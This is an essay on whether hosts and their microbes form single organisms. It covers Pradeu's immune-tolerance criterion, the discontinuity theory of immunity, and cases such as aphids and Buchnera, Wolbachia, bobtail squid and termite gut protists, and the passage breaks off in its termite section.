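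*Enterococcus gallinarum*, a gut bacterium that can cause disease, has also diverged inside mice. *Microbial Modulation of the Gut–Liver Axis in Autoimmune Liver Diseases* (2025) describes one strain that thrives in the gut's contents but is vulnerable to immune attack, and another that colonises the mucous lining and evades such attack.

The difference between a microbe's success inside a host and its usefulness to that host was even clearer in the stinkbug *Plautia stali*. Mothers smear a bacterium, *Pantoea*, on their eggs, and the young swallow it. Researchers had previously evolved a strain of *E. coli* in these insects over 13 host generations, selecting for healthier body colour. Cai, Moriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs*, compared this strain with *Pantoea*.

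| Bacterium given alone | Insects reaching adulthood | Eggs laid in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Natural *Pantoea* | 71.7 per cent | About 300 |
| Evolved *E. coli* | 56.5 per cent | Fewer than 100 |
| Ordinary *E. coli* | 3.9 per cent | Fewer than 100 |

When young insects swallowed an equal mixture of *Pantoea* and the evolved *E. coli*, the *E. coli* predominated in most of them as adults. Cai and colleagues call the evolved strain "cheater-like", although it came from a bacterium that was of almost no use to the insect, rather than from a helpful partner that stopped helping. It had also become much better at keeping young insects alive.

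*Riptortus*, the stinkbug that collects its bacteria from soil, is harder to invade, and its usual strain consistently beats others. Cai and colleagues suggest that an insect that meets many bacteria in every generation needs to pick out the right one, whereas *Plautia* receives a nearly pure dose from its mother and may have faced less selection to keep others out. Faithful inheritance might then weaken host control by making it less necessary. *Plautia* still has some defence, since *Pantoea* recovered and displaced ordinary *E. coli* by adulthood. In nature, *Pantoea* would also have a head start on the dry eggshell, so an invader would rarely get the even chance it had in the laboratory.

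## Can the immune system mark the boundary of an organism?

Hosts use their immune systems to suppress some microbes and keep others, so what the immune system accepts or attacks might show where one organism ends and the next begins. Immunologists have linked immunity to individuality since the late nineteenth century, and the philosopher Thomas Pradeu has used the idea to define an organism.

The older view comes from the Australian virologist Macfarlane Burnet, who began in the 1940s to divide what the immune system encounters into "self", which originates in the organism, and "nonself", which is everything foreign. On this view, the immune system spares self and attacks nonself, which explained why bodies reject both infections and grafts.

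Burnet thought that an animal acquires this distinction early in life. Ray Owen had found in 1945 that non-identical cattle twins, which exchange blood as embryos, still carry some of each other's red blood cells as adults. *The different meanings of tolerating the gut microbiome* (Vidal, Montes-Cobos and colleagues, 2026) describes how Peter Medawar's group followed this up by exposing inbred mice to cells from another strain and later giving them skin grafts from that strain. Mice first exposed as embryos or newborns accepted the grafts for life, but mice first exposed later did not. Foreign origin alone therefore does not make the immune system attack. Burnet still expected that in nature, the only cells present early enough would be the animal's own.

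Pradeu's *Philosophy of Immunology* describes two problems with this view. First, the immune system constantly responds to self. White blood cells eat the body's dead cells, for example, and T cells, a type of white blood cell, survive only if they react weakly to the body's own molecules. Second, the immune system tolerates vast numbers of foreign microbes in the gut, on the skin and in the lungs. Immune cells detect these microbes, contrary to what immunologists once thought, and respond to them, partly by restraining other immune cells. Burnet treated a mother's tolerance of her fetus as an exception with its own explanation, but resident microbes are harder to treat that way because almost every animal and plant has them.

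### Pradeu's criterion

The philosopher David Hull argued that biologists need a well-developed theory to determine what counts as an individual, and that evolution by natural selection was the only one they had. In *What is An Organism? An Immunological Answer*, Pradeu (2010) replied that immunology could supply another.

He defines an organism as a functionally integrated whole whose parts may have different origins. Strong biochemical interactions connect the parts locally, and immune interactions control them throughout the body. The definition needs immune interactions because two systems within one body can be nearly independent biochemically, whereas the immune system reaches all tissues.

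In a healthy body, these immune interactions continue at a medium strength. Very strong binding between an immune receptor and its target triggers an attack, and a cell whose interactions are very weak dies, as T cells do if they don't react to self at all.

To be part of an organism, something must be present in the body as well as tolerated by the immune system. Identical twins can accept each other's kidneys, but they are still two organisms. If one twin donates a kidney to the other, the kidney becomes part of the recipient.

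Under this criterion, Pradeu counts a colony of the sea squirt *Botryllus* as the organism, not each small body within it, because colonies fuse with or reject one another as wholes. A siphonophore would presumably also be one organism if its zooids share a single system of defence. *Philosophy of Immunology* counts "all (and only)" the microbes that the immune system tolerates as parts of an organism, so a mouse includes the bacteria in its gut and on its skin.

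### Change instead of foreignness

*The speed of change* (Pradeu, Jaeger and Vivier, 2013) proposed that a sudden change in the molecules that immune cells meet, rather than foreignness itself, triggers an immune response. Molecules that persist or appear slowly tend to produce tolerance. The paper called this the discontinuity theory, which developed from Pradeu's earlier continuity criterion.

Some of their evidence comes from macrophages, white blood cells that swallow microbes and damaged cells. Cells throughout the body carry a protein, CD47, that stops macrophages from eating them. Macrophages from normal mice eat red blood cells that lack CD47, but macrophages from mice without CD47 leave such cells alone. Macrophages therefore attack cells for lacking CD47 only if the cells around them normally have it. Natural killer cells, which destroy infected cells and tumour cells, also adapt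 to their surroundings, and not only in early life. They normally kill cells that lack a common surface marker, but lose this ability if researchers transfer them into an animal whose cells all lack it.

According to the theory, the response depends on *dQ*/*dt*, the rate at which the quantity of a molecule changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bacterial molecule rises from 0 to 1,000 units in a tissue. The theory predicts a strong attack if the rise takes 2 days (500 units a day) but tolerance if it takes 200 days (5 units a day), although the final amount is the same. The response also depends on the tissue and on how different the molecule is from those usually found there.

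Pradeu (2019), in *Immunology and individuality*, compares the predictions of the two theories:

| What the immune system meets | Self–nonself theory | Discontinuity theory |
|---|---|---|
| The body's own cells, working as usual | Tolerance | Tolerance |
| Rapid, uncontrolled change in the body's own cells | Tolerance | Attack |
| Persistent microbes acquired early in life | Attack | Tolerance |
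| A sudden infection, or most grafts | Attack | Attack |

According to a third theory, the immune system responds to danger, meaning damage to the body. Eberl and Pradeu object that bacterial molecules can activate the immune system without harming any cells.

Puberty and pregnancy seem to count against the discontinuity theory, because they transform the body without provoking an attack. Pradeu and colleagues reply that immune cells meet the new molecules gradually and in small quantities. Autoimmune diseases, in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues, are also hard for the theory to explain because they can last for years while the target stays in place. The researchers suggest that the target molecules keep changing or that immune cells meet them only intermittently, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this. Unless someone measures the rate of change independently, almost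 any attack could be explained afterwards as a response to a sudden change.

*Dynamical model and geometric insights in the discontinuity theory of immunity* (Mauffette Denis, Mochulska et al., 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how an infection's speed of growth could affect whether the immune system eliminates it. In the model, the infection grows at a rate *r* while T cells multiply and kill infected cells. A fast infection provokes a surge of T cells large enough to push the number of infected cells below the minimum the infection needs to survive. A slow infection provokes a weaker surge, so some infected cells remain and the two populations settle into a balance. With the chosen settings, the outcome switched sharply from persistence to elimination at about *r* = 4, although a large enough starting dose always led to elimination.

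No cell in this model has to measure the rate of change, which makes the theory more plausible. But in the balanced state, T cells keep killing infected cells while the infection keeps producing new ones, so the model is a poor description of a bacterium that has become part of its host.

### Tolerance in the mammalian gut

A single layer of cells separates the contents of the gut from the tissue beneath. These cells produce mucus, in which many bacteria live. They also produce an enzyme that stops a component of some bacteria's outer surface from causing inflammation. Zebrafish that lack this enzyme develop inflamed guts unless they grow up without microbes.

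IgA antibodies in the gut can neutralise a toxin without harming the bacterium that made it, and they can help useful bacteria settle. According to Vidal and colleagues, the gut bacterium *Bacteroides fragilis* colonises previously microbe-free mice less successfully if the mice cannot make IgA.

Regulatory T cells restrain other immune cells. Some come from the thymus, the organ where T cells mature, while others develop in the gut in response to food and microbes. Butyrate from gut bacteria promotes their development in the gut, and mice raised without microbes have fewer regulatory T cells in the colon.

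Researchers showed the importance of regulatory T cells by transferring T cells into rodents that had none. One group of T cells from healthy animals caused bowel inflammation if the recipients had gut bacteria, but regulatory T cells prevented it. Healthy animals therefore have T cells that can cause disease in response to their own gut bacteria, and tolerance depends on regulatory T cells suppressing them.

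The timing of exposure matters too. When young mammals switch from milk to solid food, their gut bacteria multiply and change, which prompts a group of regulatory T cells to develop. Weaning too early or giving antibiotics during weaning can prevent this and leave the animal prone to inflammatory disease as an adult. A large change in the microbiome can promote tolerance if it comes at the right age, so the speed of the change cannot be the only factor. Pradeu and colleagues accept that tolerance has other causes and that even a sudden exposure may sometimes produce it.

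### A partner from seawater

The Hawaiian bobtail squid, *Euprymna scolopes*, has a light organ that houses the luminous bacterium *Vibrio fischeri*. The squid hatch without the bacteria and acquire them from seawater, where adults have released them. *The holobiont as a unit of selection* (2017) notes that the light organ cannot mature fully without these bacteria and that the squid's immune system specifically tolerates them.

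The squid selects against bacteria that do not glow, and it expels about nine-tenths of its luminous bacteria each dawn. The rest multiply during the day, so the organ is full again by night.

On Pradeu's criterion, a bacterium from the sea becomes part of the squid when it settles in the light organ and stops being part of it when the squid expels it. A sister cell that stays in the organ is still part of the squid. The squid still tolerates this kind of bacterium, so the expelled cell's status changed because its location did. This is no stranger than a person shedding skin cells, but it means that tolerance alone is not enough to determine the organism's boundary.

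The squid also lacks the T cells and antibodies on which much of a mammal's tolerance depends. Vidal and colleagues reserve the term "immunological tolerance" for the control of such adaptive defences, which excludes an invertebrate's tolerance of its microbes. Pradeu defines immunity more widely, to include any system whose receptors bind to specific molecules and can trigger the destruction of whatever carries them. Insects, plants and many bacteria have such systems. The bacteria store pieces of viral DNA, which they use to recognise the same virus later and cut up its genetic material.

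Under this wider definition, the criterion could apply to nearly all life, but the evidence for tolerance has to come from very different mechanisms. In a lichen, for instance, biologists would have to show that the fungus's defences monitor the algae and spare them. A gut bacterium with its own defences against viruses would also count as an organism inside a larger one. Pradeu accepts that immune processes can define individuals at several levels, and he looks for the level at which they are most integrated.

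### Hard cases

The gut is open to the outside at both ends, so one could argue that gut bacteria live outside the body. Pradeu replies that bacteria persist in eight of the ten organ systems in mammals, so the body has many such interfaces with the outside. This makes it harder to treat the skin as the organism's boundary, but it does not show that everything in the gut is part of the organism. Mammals also develop immune tolerance to food, but Pradeu can exclude food because his criterion covers only living things. He can also exclude a bacterium swallowed with one meal because he requires regular contact with the immune system.

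A fetus is alive, stays inside its mother for months and exchanges materials with her. Her immune system tolerates it even though half its genes come from the father. By this criterion, it seems to be part of her until birth. Pradeu accepts organisms at several levels, so he could reply that the fetus can be an organism in its own right while also being part of a larger one.

Transplants from unrelated donors make the meaning of "tolerated" unclear, because the recipient usually needs drugs that suppress the immune system. If an organ is tolerated whenever the body does not reject it, these drugs help a new kidney become part of the recipient. But if tolerance requires a normally working immune system, the kidney may never become a part, even if it cleans the recipient's blood for 20 years. Most people would call it a part because of what it does.

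In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin. *How many ways can you die?* (2022) explains that, on the immunological view, a cell can stop being part of the organism when the immune system no longer tolerates it, as may happen in cancer. An insulin-making cell under attack would then no longer be part of the organism, although the body still depends on its insulin. Pradeu could say that a cell remains a part until the immune system has eliminated it. But then an invading bacterium under attack would also seem to be a part until it dies, unless some other condition excludes it.

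### Membership or controlled coexistence?

Parasites are the hardest case for the criterion. Pradeu accepts that parasites a mouse has long tolerated are parts of the mouse. In *Organisms or biological individuals?* (2016), he also counts tolerated microbes as parts whether or not they contribute anything. He prefers this because terms such as "cooperation" and "mutualism" are often ambiguous.

But a parasite can cause its host's immune system to tolerate it. The worm *Syphacia obvelata* increases the number of regulatory T cells in its host, which may help the worm survive and also reduces inflammation in the gut. Under Pradeu's criterion, the worm can count as part of the organism without evidence that worm and host evolved to benefit each other, which Queller and Strassmann would require.

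Hosts can also limit the damage from an infection without reducing the number of microbes, an ability immunologists call disease tolerance. People with one form of thalassaemia, an inherited blood condition, can carry as many malaria parasites as other people but suffer less anaemia and are less likely to die. Disease tolerance differs from the restraint of T cells in the gut, but both can leave a microbe in place. *The immune system as a regulator of normal physiology* (2026) lists disease tolerance alongside the microbiome in explaining how continuous stimulation leads to tolerance. If lasting coexistence were enough for membership in an organism, some malaria parasites would be parts of the people they infect.

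Even members of one species that tolerate each other can be in conflict. For example, after two *Botryllus* colonies fuse, one can take over the reproduction of both.

Tolerance is therefore good evidence of controlled coexistence but weak evidence that a microbe is part of the organism. Pradeu's full definition also requires the parts to interact strongly within a functionally integrated whole. That would favour a bacterium that feeds the colon over a harmless one that does nothing for the host, even though the host tolerates both. *A pluralistic view of holobionts in the context of process ontology* (2022) treats tolerance as only one of three arguments for counting a holobiont as an organism, along with the microbes' activity and their position in the body.

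Pradeu could reply that conflict and separate reproduction matter for deciding what counts as an evolutionary individual, whereas he is defining physiological individuals. In his 2016 paper, a human with gut microbes scores high as a physiological individual and low as an evolutionary one, while an insect with inherited microbes scores high as both.

He also argues that starting from the physiological individual can correct mistakes about evolution. Janzen, like Huxley, counted a whole clone of aphids as one individual. But each aphid carries its own *Buchnera* bacteria, and a single-letter change in the bacteria's DNA can alter how well the aphid copes with heat. Two aphids from the same egg can therefore differ in fitness and pass the difference on, so natural selection can favour one over the other. This is a good objection to Janzen and Huxley's view, but it depends on aphids inheriting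 their *Buchnera*, not merely tolerating them.

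## Is a host with its microbes an organism or a community?

Queller and Strassmann judge whether a host and its microbes form a single organism by how much the partners cooperate and how little they conflict. An aphid with its inherited *Buchnera* is one of the few host–microbe pairs they accept.

An animal can do a useful job for its host without the two being one organism. The marine crustacean *Cymothoa exigua* damages a fish's tongue until only a stump is left, then clings to the stump and takes the tongue's place. The fish keeps feeding, and may be better off with the crustacean than with no tongue at all. But the two reproduce separately, many fish never acquire a crustacean, and some lose theirs as they grow. Crustaceans of this kind also stunt their hosts' growth and can make them anaemic. Queller and Strassmann therefore count the pair as two organisms, a fish and its parasite.

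### Aphids and *Buchnera*

Aphids feed on plant sap, which is short of several amino acids they need. *Buchnera* bacteria live inside special aphid cells and make these amino acids. *Aphids acquired symbiotic genes via lateral gene transfer* reports that aphids have passed the bacteria strictly from one generation to the next for more than 100 million years, and that neither partner can now reproduce without the other.

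Each young aphid starts with only a small sample of its mother's *Buchnera* bacteria, genetically equivalent to about 10 to 20 cells. If the sample were equivalent to 15 cells, chance alone would remove about 7 per cent of the genetic diversity among an aphid's *Buchnera* in each aphid generation, and about 97 per cent over 50 generations. The bacteria in one aphid are therefore close relatives, which favours cooperation among them.

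Because only females pass on *Buchnera*, a strain could in principle spread by harming an aphid's sons if this produced more daughters. Nobody has reported such a strain. Queller and Strassmann suggest that *Buchnera* is poorly equipped for conflict because its small populations have allowed its genome to decay. It has only 400 to 600 genes left. The lost genes include many that control growth and division, and *Effect of Host Genotype on Symbiont Titer in the Aphid—Buchnera Symbiosis* takes this as a sign that the aphid largely controls the number of bacteria.

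*Buchnera* has kept genes for making essential amino acids while losing most others, as we would expect if bacteria in well-fed aphids left more descendants. It may therefore benefit from feeding its host, even though the host controls it so closely.

Some competition remains. When researchers bred aphids that each carried two closely related *Buchnera* strains, one strain often displaced the other quickly. In one case the winner was a new mutant that had no detectable effect on the aphids. *Coordination of host and symbiont gene expression reveals a metabolic tug-of-war* (Smith and Moran, 2020) compared seven aphid clones that carried different amounts of *Buchnera*. The aphids and bacteria adjusted the expression of their genes for growth and for making amino acids in opposite directions. This suggests their interests differ somewhat, but neither experiment found harm serious enough to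 overturn the conclusion.

### *Wolbachia*

*Wolbachia* bacteria infect many insects and other arthropods. Like *Buchnera*, they live inside their hosts' cells and pass to offspring mainly through the eggs. But Queller and Strassmann do not count them as part of the host, because the bacteria often gain by harming it.

Vertical transmission through only one sex can favour harm to the host. In some crustaceans, for example, *Wolbachia* turns males, which cannot transmit it, into females, which can. Suppose an infected mother would normally have five daughters and five sons. A strain that turns the sons into daughters but reduces her brood by two leaves her with eight daughters, so eight of her young can transmit the bacterium instead of five. *Endosymbiosis* describes how spider mites evolved genes that reduce *Wolbachia*'s bias towards daughters.

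*Buchnera* would also benefit from doing the same, so the route of transmission cannot explain the difference. Queller and Strassmann suggest that *Wolbachia* has kept more ability to evolve against its host. It sometimes moves to new host species, its strains exchange genes, and it still carries the kind of mobile DNA that long-isolated symbionts usually lose.

A host can even depend on *Wolbachia*. *A Symbiotic View of Life* (Gilbert, Sapp and Tauber, 2012) cites a wasp, *Asobara*, whose ovaries die without signals from the bacterium. This pair might be a better candidate for an organism than most, but only if the bacterium otherwise does the wasp little harm.

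### Cuckoos and gut bacteria

Queller and Strassmann's condition that partners must have evolved to benefit each other excludes captured ants that work for their captors and birds that feed cuckoo chicks. The birds' parental care evolved to raise their own young, and birds that cuckoos exploit tend to evolve ways of rejecting cuckoo eggs. Queller and Strassmann argue that without the condition, even a fish that swims towards an anglerfish's lure might count as cooperating.

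The same condition matters for gut bacteria, because those whose help is only a by-product do not meet it.

Queller and Strassmann think a human with gut microbes is unlikely to be an organism, because many of the microbes come from outside the family and the mixture is unstable. Some gut microbes in other animals also spend much of their time outside a host, where selection may favour different traits. The community contains many species and much genetic variation, which no narrow bottleneck removes, so less helpful microbes can outgrow the rest.

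| | Aphid and *Buchnera* | Insect and *Wolbachia* | Human and gut microbes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | From mother to offspring | Mostly from mother to offspring, with occasional moves between hosts | Partly from the mother, partly from other people and the surroundings |
| Bottleneck | Narrow, so the bacteria are nearly uniform | The egg, though different strains sometimes mix | Too wide to make the microbes uniform |
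| Conflict | Little known | Often substantial | Likely, but poorly measured |
| Queller and Strassmann's verdict | One organism | Not one organism | Not one organism |

Queller and Strassmann's verdict on humans and their microbes is less direct than the other two because, they say, researchers have yet to measure how much cooperation and conflict a gut community contains. They argue instead from the absence of conditions that usually help organisms to evolve. They also cite a zebrafish study in which a model based only on chance and dispersal explained much of the gut community's makeup at every age, although older fish showed some signs of selecting their microbes.

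Vertical transmission and controlled conflict do not guarantee that a host and its microbes count as an organism either. The European beewolf, a wasp, carries *Streptomyces* bacteria in its antennae and smears them on the cells where its larvae grow, which protects the larvae from fungi. Queller and Strassmann record both conditions for this pair but still list it among the non-organisms. They do not explain why, but perhaps protection from fungi is too narrow a form of cooperation.

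### The case for a community

Skillings argues in *Holobionts and the Ecology of Organisms* that most holobionts have more in common with ecological communities than with organisms. He imagines a doctor with poor hygiene who delivers a baby and passes on a gut bacterium. The baby's holobiont descends from its mother's if we follow the human lineage, but from the doctor's if we follow the bacterium. People choose the mother because the host is large and long-lived, but Skillings thinks that natural selection gives no reason to prefer either lineage.

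Some hosts and their microbes are only loosely joined. Many corals, for example, can change the mixture of algae in their tissues. Young corals with one group of algae, clade C, grow two to three times as fast as those with another, clade D, but clade D copes better with heat, so whether clade D helps or hinders a coral can depend on how hot the year is.

Dependence does not prove that partners evolved to cooperate. If a bacterium leaks a vitamin into its surroundings, a neighbour that loses its own genes for making the vitamin saves energy and may spread, but it then needs the leaky bacterium. Such losses can make the members of a whole community depend on one another without any of them evolving to help another.

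Even if every microbe cooperated with the host, the microbes would still compete with one another for food and space. Skillings accepts that a host and one of its symbionts may form a single unit within a larger community. Queller and Strassmann, for instance, count the aphid and its *Buchnera* as one organism, and any other bacteria in the aphid have to qualify separately.

Queller and Strassmann also recommend community ecology for studying complex holobionts, and point out that no ecologist would call a forest an organism. But a host, unlike a forest, can evolve to control its residents. *The island biology of the host microbiome* (2026) compares hosts to islands that species colonise, and notes that they differ in the same way. Queller and Strassmann consider this possibility but doubt that hosts can keep up with microbes, which evolve much faster.

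### The case for one functional whole

Gilbert and colleagues argue that animals are not single-species individuals by any of biology's usual criteria, including anatomy, development, metabolism and immunity. Part of their anatomical argument relies on the outdated estimate of about ten bacteria for every human cell, but their other examples do not.

One of the best examples is a mealybug whose cells contain a bacterium, *Tremblaya*, which contains another bacterium, *Moranella*. The three partners make the amino acid phenylalanine by combining their enzymes, and none could make it alone. *Moranella* has the genes for three of the enzymes, *Tremblaya* for five others and the insect for the last.

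Development can also depend on microbes. Mice raised without them have too few blood vessels in the gut and a poorly developed immune system. But developmental dependence alone cannot make two species one organism in Queller and Strassmann's sense. Gilbert and colleagues' examples include the large blue butterfly, whose caterpillar tricks ants into carrying it to their nest, where it eats their young. The butterfly needs the ants to complete its development, but it harms them.

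Gilbert and colleagues answer the problem of conflict by arguing that the immune system admits useful microbes and suppresses cheats. In weevils, for example, an antimicrobial protein stops symbiotic bacteria from dividing. When researchers block its production, the bacteria escape from the cells that house them and spread through the insect.

Such policing is compatible with being an organism, since honeybee workers also police one another. But Gilbert and colleagues count microbes that the immune system controls as members of the holobiont, and those that escape its control as pathogens. If escaping control means a microbe is not a member, the holobiont will seem harmonious no matter how much conflict the host contains.

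Later defenders draw the boundary more widely. In *The disciplinary matrix of holobiont biology*, Bordenstein and colleagues (2024) include microbes whose effects range from essential to harmful or negligible. They say that host and microbial genes together account for more of the variation in human traits such as body mass index and fasting glucose than either does alone. In their view, the holobiont concept leads researchers to ask new questions and is more than a change of vocabulary.

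### Idle microbes and a bee's flower

In a preprint posted in May 2026, *The holobiont is not a useful model for most host-microbiome interactions*, the biologist Gavin Douglas and the philosopher Andrew Inkpen recommend dropping the word "holobiont" in most cases. They object that the usual boundary of a holobiont includes too much and leaves out too much. For example, a honeybee's holobiont includes a gut bacterium that doesn't affect its host but excludes the flower that feeds the bee.

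Defenders can reply that the flower is a separate holobiont interacting with the bee. Douglas and Inkpen say that this restates the definition without justifying it. Location distinguishes the gut bacterium from the flower, but the term "host and microbiota" already conveys that. If membership depends on how strongly the partners affect each other, the idle bacterium should be left out and the flower might belong.

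A narrower term, "metaorganism", covers only microbes that affect how the host functions. But one group of microbes helps a bee recycle waste nitrogen, while another helps it digest the walls of pollen grains. A researcher studying nitrogen and another studying pollen would therefore include different microbes in the same bee's metaorganism. Douglas and Inkpen would prefer each researcher to name the organisms involved.

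They also question the argument from human traits. Diet can affect both a person's weight and their gut bacteria, so the bacteria may predict weight without influencing it. Almost any detailed measurement of the body would also help predict a trait.

Bordenstein and colleagues link their argument to "missing heritability", the gap between the large genetic effects estimated from twin studies and the smaller ones that researchers can trace to particular DNA variants. Douglas and Inkpen reply that the similarity of identical twins' microbes is not enough to show that microbes fill this gap. If the twins' shared genes lead them to acquire similar microbes, the estimates from twin studies already include the result as a genetic effect, and adding the microbes would count it twice.

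### Scott Gilbert's reply

Scott Gilbert defended the holobiont concept in a June 2026 comment on Douglas and Inkpen's preprint. He argued that the concept came from anatomy and physiology and describes what an organism is, so critics should not judge it mainly by evolutionary theory. Cattle, for example, have no genes for enzymes that digest plant cell walls and rely on microbes to digest them, so he does not consider the microbes an optional addition to the cow.

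Gilbert also described a two-way relationship in the mouse gut. The bacterium *Bacteroides thetaiotaomicron* causes gut cells to make a protein that helps blood vessels form and kills some of the bacterium's competitors. The host's bile, in turn, causes the bacterium to make enzymes that help it settle. This is better evidence of integration than one-way dependence would be, although it concerns one species among hundreds. Gilbert goes too far when he says that without gut microbes, the mother's immune system kills the embryos, since laboratories maintain colonies of microbe-free mice by breeding them.

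Douglas and Inkpen replied four days later that they accept that microbes are important in development and physiology. They find "holobiont" easier to defend for partners that cannot live apart, but they do not think Gilbert's examples justify including every microbe in the gut. They updated the preprint in September without changing its main conclusion.

### Evidence and vocabulary

Some of these disagreements are about evidence. If it turned out that most of a host's microbes had evolved to help it, and that hosts reliably suppressed the rest, Queller and Strassmann would have reason to change their conclusion.

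No experiment could settle whether a cow and its microbes should be called an "organism". Both sides agree that the cow needs the microbes to digest grass. Gilbert thinks this shared physiology is enough, while Queller and Strassmann also require very low conflict and help that evolved to benefit the partner. Skillings deliberately leaves physiological individuality aside because that concept puts the host first, so his argument does not refute Gilbert's strongest claim. The question also does not depend on which sense of "unit of selection" is used, since a physiological whole need not be a unit of selection.

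Whether "holobiont" is a useful word is partly a practical matter. Bordenstein and colleagues value it for bringing microbiology into the study of animals and plants, and Douglas and Inkpen acknowledge some evidence that people who encounter the idea feel more connected to nature. But readers cannot tell from the word whether an author means every microbe in a host, only the persistent ones, or only those that affect the host. For a study of digestion, "the cow and its fibre-digesting microbes" is longer than "holobiont" but much clearer.

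## Is a termite with its gut microbes one organism?

Termites are social insects that descend from cockroaches. A typical colony has a king and queen that breed and many workers that do not. Like a cow, a wood-eating termite needs microbes to digest its food. Each worker's hindgut contains protists, which are single-celled organisms with nuclei, and many of these protists carry bacteria on their surface or inside the cell.

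All termite families have symbiotic gut protists except the Termitidae, or higher termites, which lost them. Nalepa (2017), in *What Kills the Hindgut Flagellates of Lower Termites*, counts nearly 450 described species from termites and *Cryptocercus*, a wood-eating cockroach that is the termites' closest living relative. Biologists have not found these protists living free. A single worker of the Japanese termite *Reticulitermes speratus* can carry 16 species and nearly 100,000 protist cells, according to Inagaki, Igai and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission dynamics of symbiotic protist communities in the termite gut*.

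### From wood to food

The termite chews wood into small particles and starts to digest them with its own enzymes. In the hindgut, protists swallow the particles and break down the cellulose into sugars, which they ferment into acetate, hydrogen and carbon dioxide. The termite absorbs the acetate, which still holds most of the sugar's energy, and uses it for fuel and growth. Some bacteria combine the hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make more acetate. Removing the hydrogen also helps the protists, because a build-up would slow their fermentation.

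Wood contains very little nitrogen, which termites need to make proteins. Gut bacteria capture nitrogen gas from the air and use it to build amino acids. *The functional evolution of termite gut microbiota* reports genes for capturing nitrogen in every termite family. These genes were about 24 times as abundant in the guts of wood-eating termites as in those of soil-eating termites, whose food contains more nitrogen. Termites can obtain some of this nitrogen by swallowing hindgut fluid from nestmates and digesting the microbes in it.

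### Termites without protists

In the 1920s, the American zoologist Lemuel Cleveland showed that termites depend on their protists. Termites that had lost their protists but still had gut bacteria starved on a diet of wood or cellulose unless he gave them protists again. Trager (1980), in *Lemuel Roscoe Cleveland*, calls this the first clear proof of a mutualism between an animal and microbes inside it.

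Cleveland could also remove some protists and leave others. A large termite from the Pacific coast of North America had four species of them. Six days without food eliminated *Trichonympha*, and eight days eliminated *Leidyopsis* as well. One day in pure oxygen killed only *Trichomonas*, and three days killed all four. *Les effets de l'inanition et de l'oxygénation sur la symbiose* (Cleveland, 1925) reports that the treatments did not harm the termites themselves and compares how long the termites lived afterwards.

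| Protists present | Survival on wood |
|---|---|
| *Trichonympha* or *Leidyopsis* | Indefinite |
| *Trichomonas*, without either of the larger species | No more than 60 to 70 days on average |
| Only *Streblomastix* | No benefit to the termite |
| None | 3 to 4 weeks |

The evidence is better for *Leidyopsis* than for *Trichonympha*, because every treatment he listed that spared *Trichonympha* also spared *Leidyopsis*. When *Trichonympha* disappeared, *Leidyopsis* multiplied and took its place. The termite therefore needed a protist that could digest wood, but not a particular species. The increase suggests that the two species normally compete for wood or space.

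These experiments could not separate a protist's contribution from that of its bacteria. Oxygen can kill bacteria as well as protists, and restoring a protist also restores the bacteria living on and inside it.

### *Mixotricha* and the bacteria that move it

*Mixotricha paradoxa* is a protist up to half a millimetre long that lives only in the Australian termite *Mastotermes darwiniensis*. Thousands of corkscrew-shaped bacteria called spirochaetes cover most of its surface. They attach to small brackets on the cell and push it along by beating in waves. *Mixotricha* has four flagella but uses them only to steer. *Motility Control of Symbionts and Organelles by the Eukaryotic Cell* reports that *Mixotricha* cannot move if starvation or antibiotics remove or disable the spirochaetes.

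In *Functional division of labor in motility, lignocellulose digestion, and nitrogen metabolism* (2025), Fu, Liu and colleagues studied the genes of *Mixotricha* and its three main bacterial partners. They cut single protists with a tiny blade to collect the surface bacteria without the protist's nucleus, and drew out the internal bacteria through a fine glass tube. They sequenced RNA from *Mixotricha* itself to find out which of its genes were active.

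| Partner | Genome size | Work suggested by its genes |
|---|---|---|
| *Mixotricha* | Not yet known | Digests cellulose and hemicellulose, another component of wood |
| *Propulsinema*, the main surface spirochaete | 3.9 million DNA letters | Swims and captures nitrogen |
| *Synergitannerella*, a rod-shaped surface bacterium | 3.2 million | Digests hemicellulose and pectin |
| *Endomicrobiellum*, an internal bacterium | 1.15 million | Makes nine amino acids and the building blocks of DNA for *Mixotricha* |

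The digestive enzymes of *Mixotricha* and *Synergitannerella* overlap little. *Mixotricha* had active genes from 29 families of enzymes that cut sugar chains and *Synergitannerella* had genes from 20, but they shared only six families. *Mixotricha* also seems to supply *Endomicrobiellum* with three amino acids that the bacterium cannot make.

These exchanges were predicted from genes rather than measured. The RNA probably represents only about 60 per cent of *Mixotricha*'s genes, so some abilities that it appears to lack may have gone undetected. Nor does having the right genes show that a protist and its bacteria can feed a termite. Fu and colleagues describe earlier work on a related termite in which the bacteria on *Streblomastix* had genes for digesting wood and capturing nitrogen, yet Cleveland's termites lived no longer with *Streblomastix* than without any protists.

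*Mixotricha* may also eat its partners. Fu and colleagues saw spirochaetes, and rods resembling *Endomicrobiellum*, in compartments where it digests food. This could be a conflict of interest. But if the bacteria on one protist are close relatives, those it eats might help the survivors by feeding the cell that carries them. Alternatively, *Mixotricha* might exploit bacteria that have not evolved to feed it. The genomes do not show which is the case.

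### Nitrogen from inside *Pseudotrichonympha*

*Pseudotrichonympha grassii*, a protist in the Formosan termite *Coptotermes formosanus*, swims with thousands of its own flagella. Its important partner is a bacterium that lives inside its cell. A large termite protist can hold about 100,000 such bacteria, according to the microbiologist Moriya Ohkuma's slides, *Complete Genome of Uncultured*.

Hongoh, Sharma and colleagues (2008), in *Genome of an endosymbiont coupling N2 fixation to cellulolysis within protist cells*, sequenced the bacterium's genome of 1,114,206 DNA letters. It makes up about 70 per cent of the bacterial cells in the termite's gut. It has the genes for capturing nitrogen, which takes a lot of energy. The protist it lives in releases sugar from wood, so the protist can supply that energy and receive nitrogen compounds in return. *Elucidating the structure, and composition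 of bacterial symbionts* describes the bacterium as the most important nitrogen-capturing microbe in this termite's gut.

In *Partners in crime* (Asia Research News, 2009), Hongoh said that the bacterium "has evolved like an organelle" and cannot live outside its host cell. The bacterium is still much less reduced than a human mitochondrion, which has only about 16,600 DNA letters and gets most of its proteins from the rest of the cell.

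### Losing the protists and getting them back

Termites feed one another droplets of hindgut fluid containing live protists and bacteria. Workers need these droplets because they lose their protists whenever they moult. Inagaki and colleagues counted an average of about 79,000 protists in *Reticulitermes* workers and none in workers that had just moulted.

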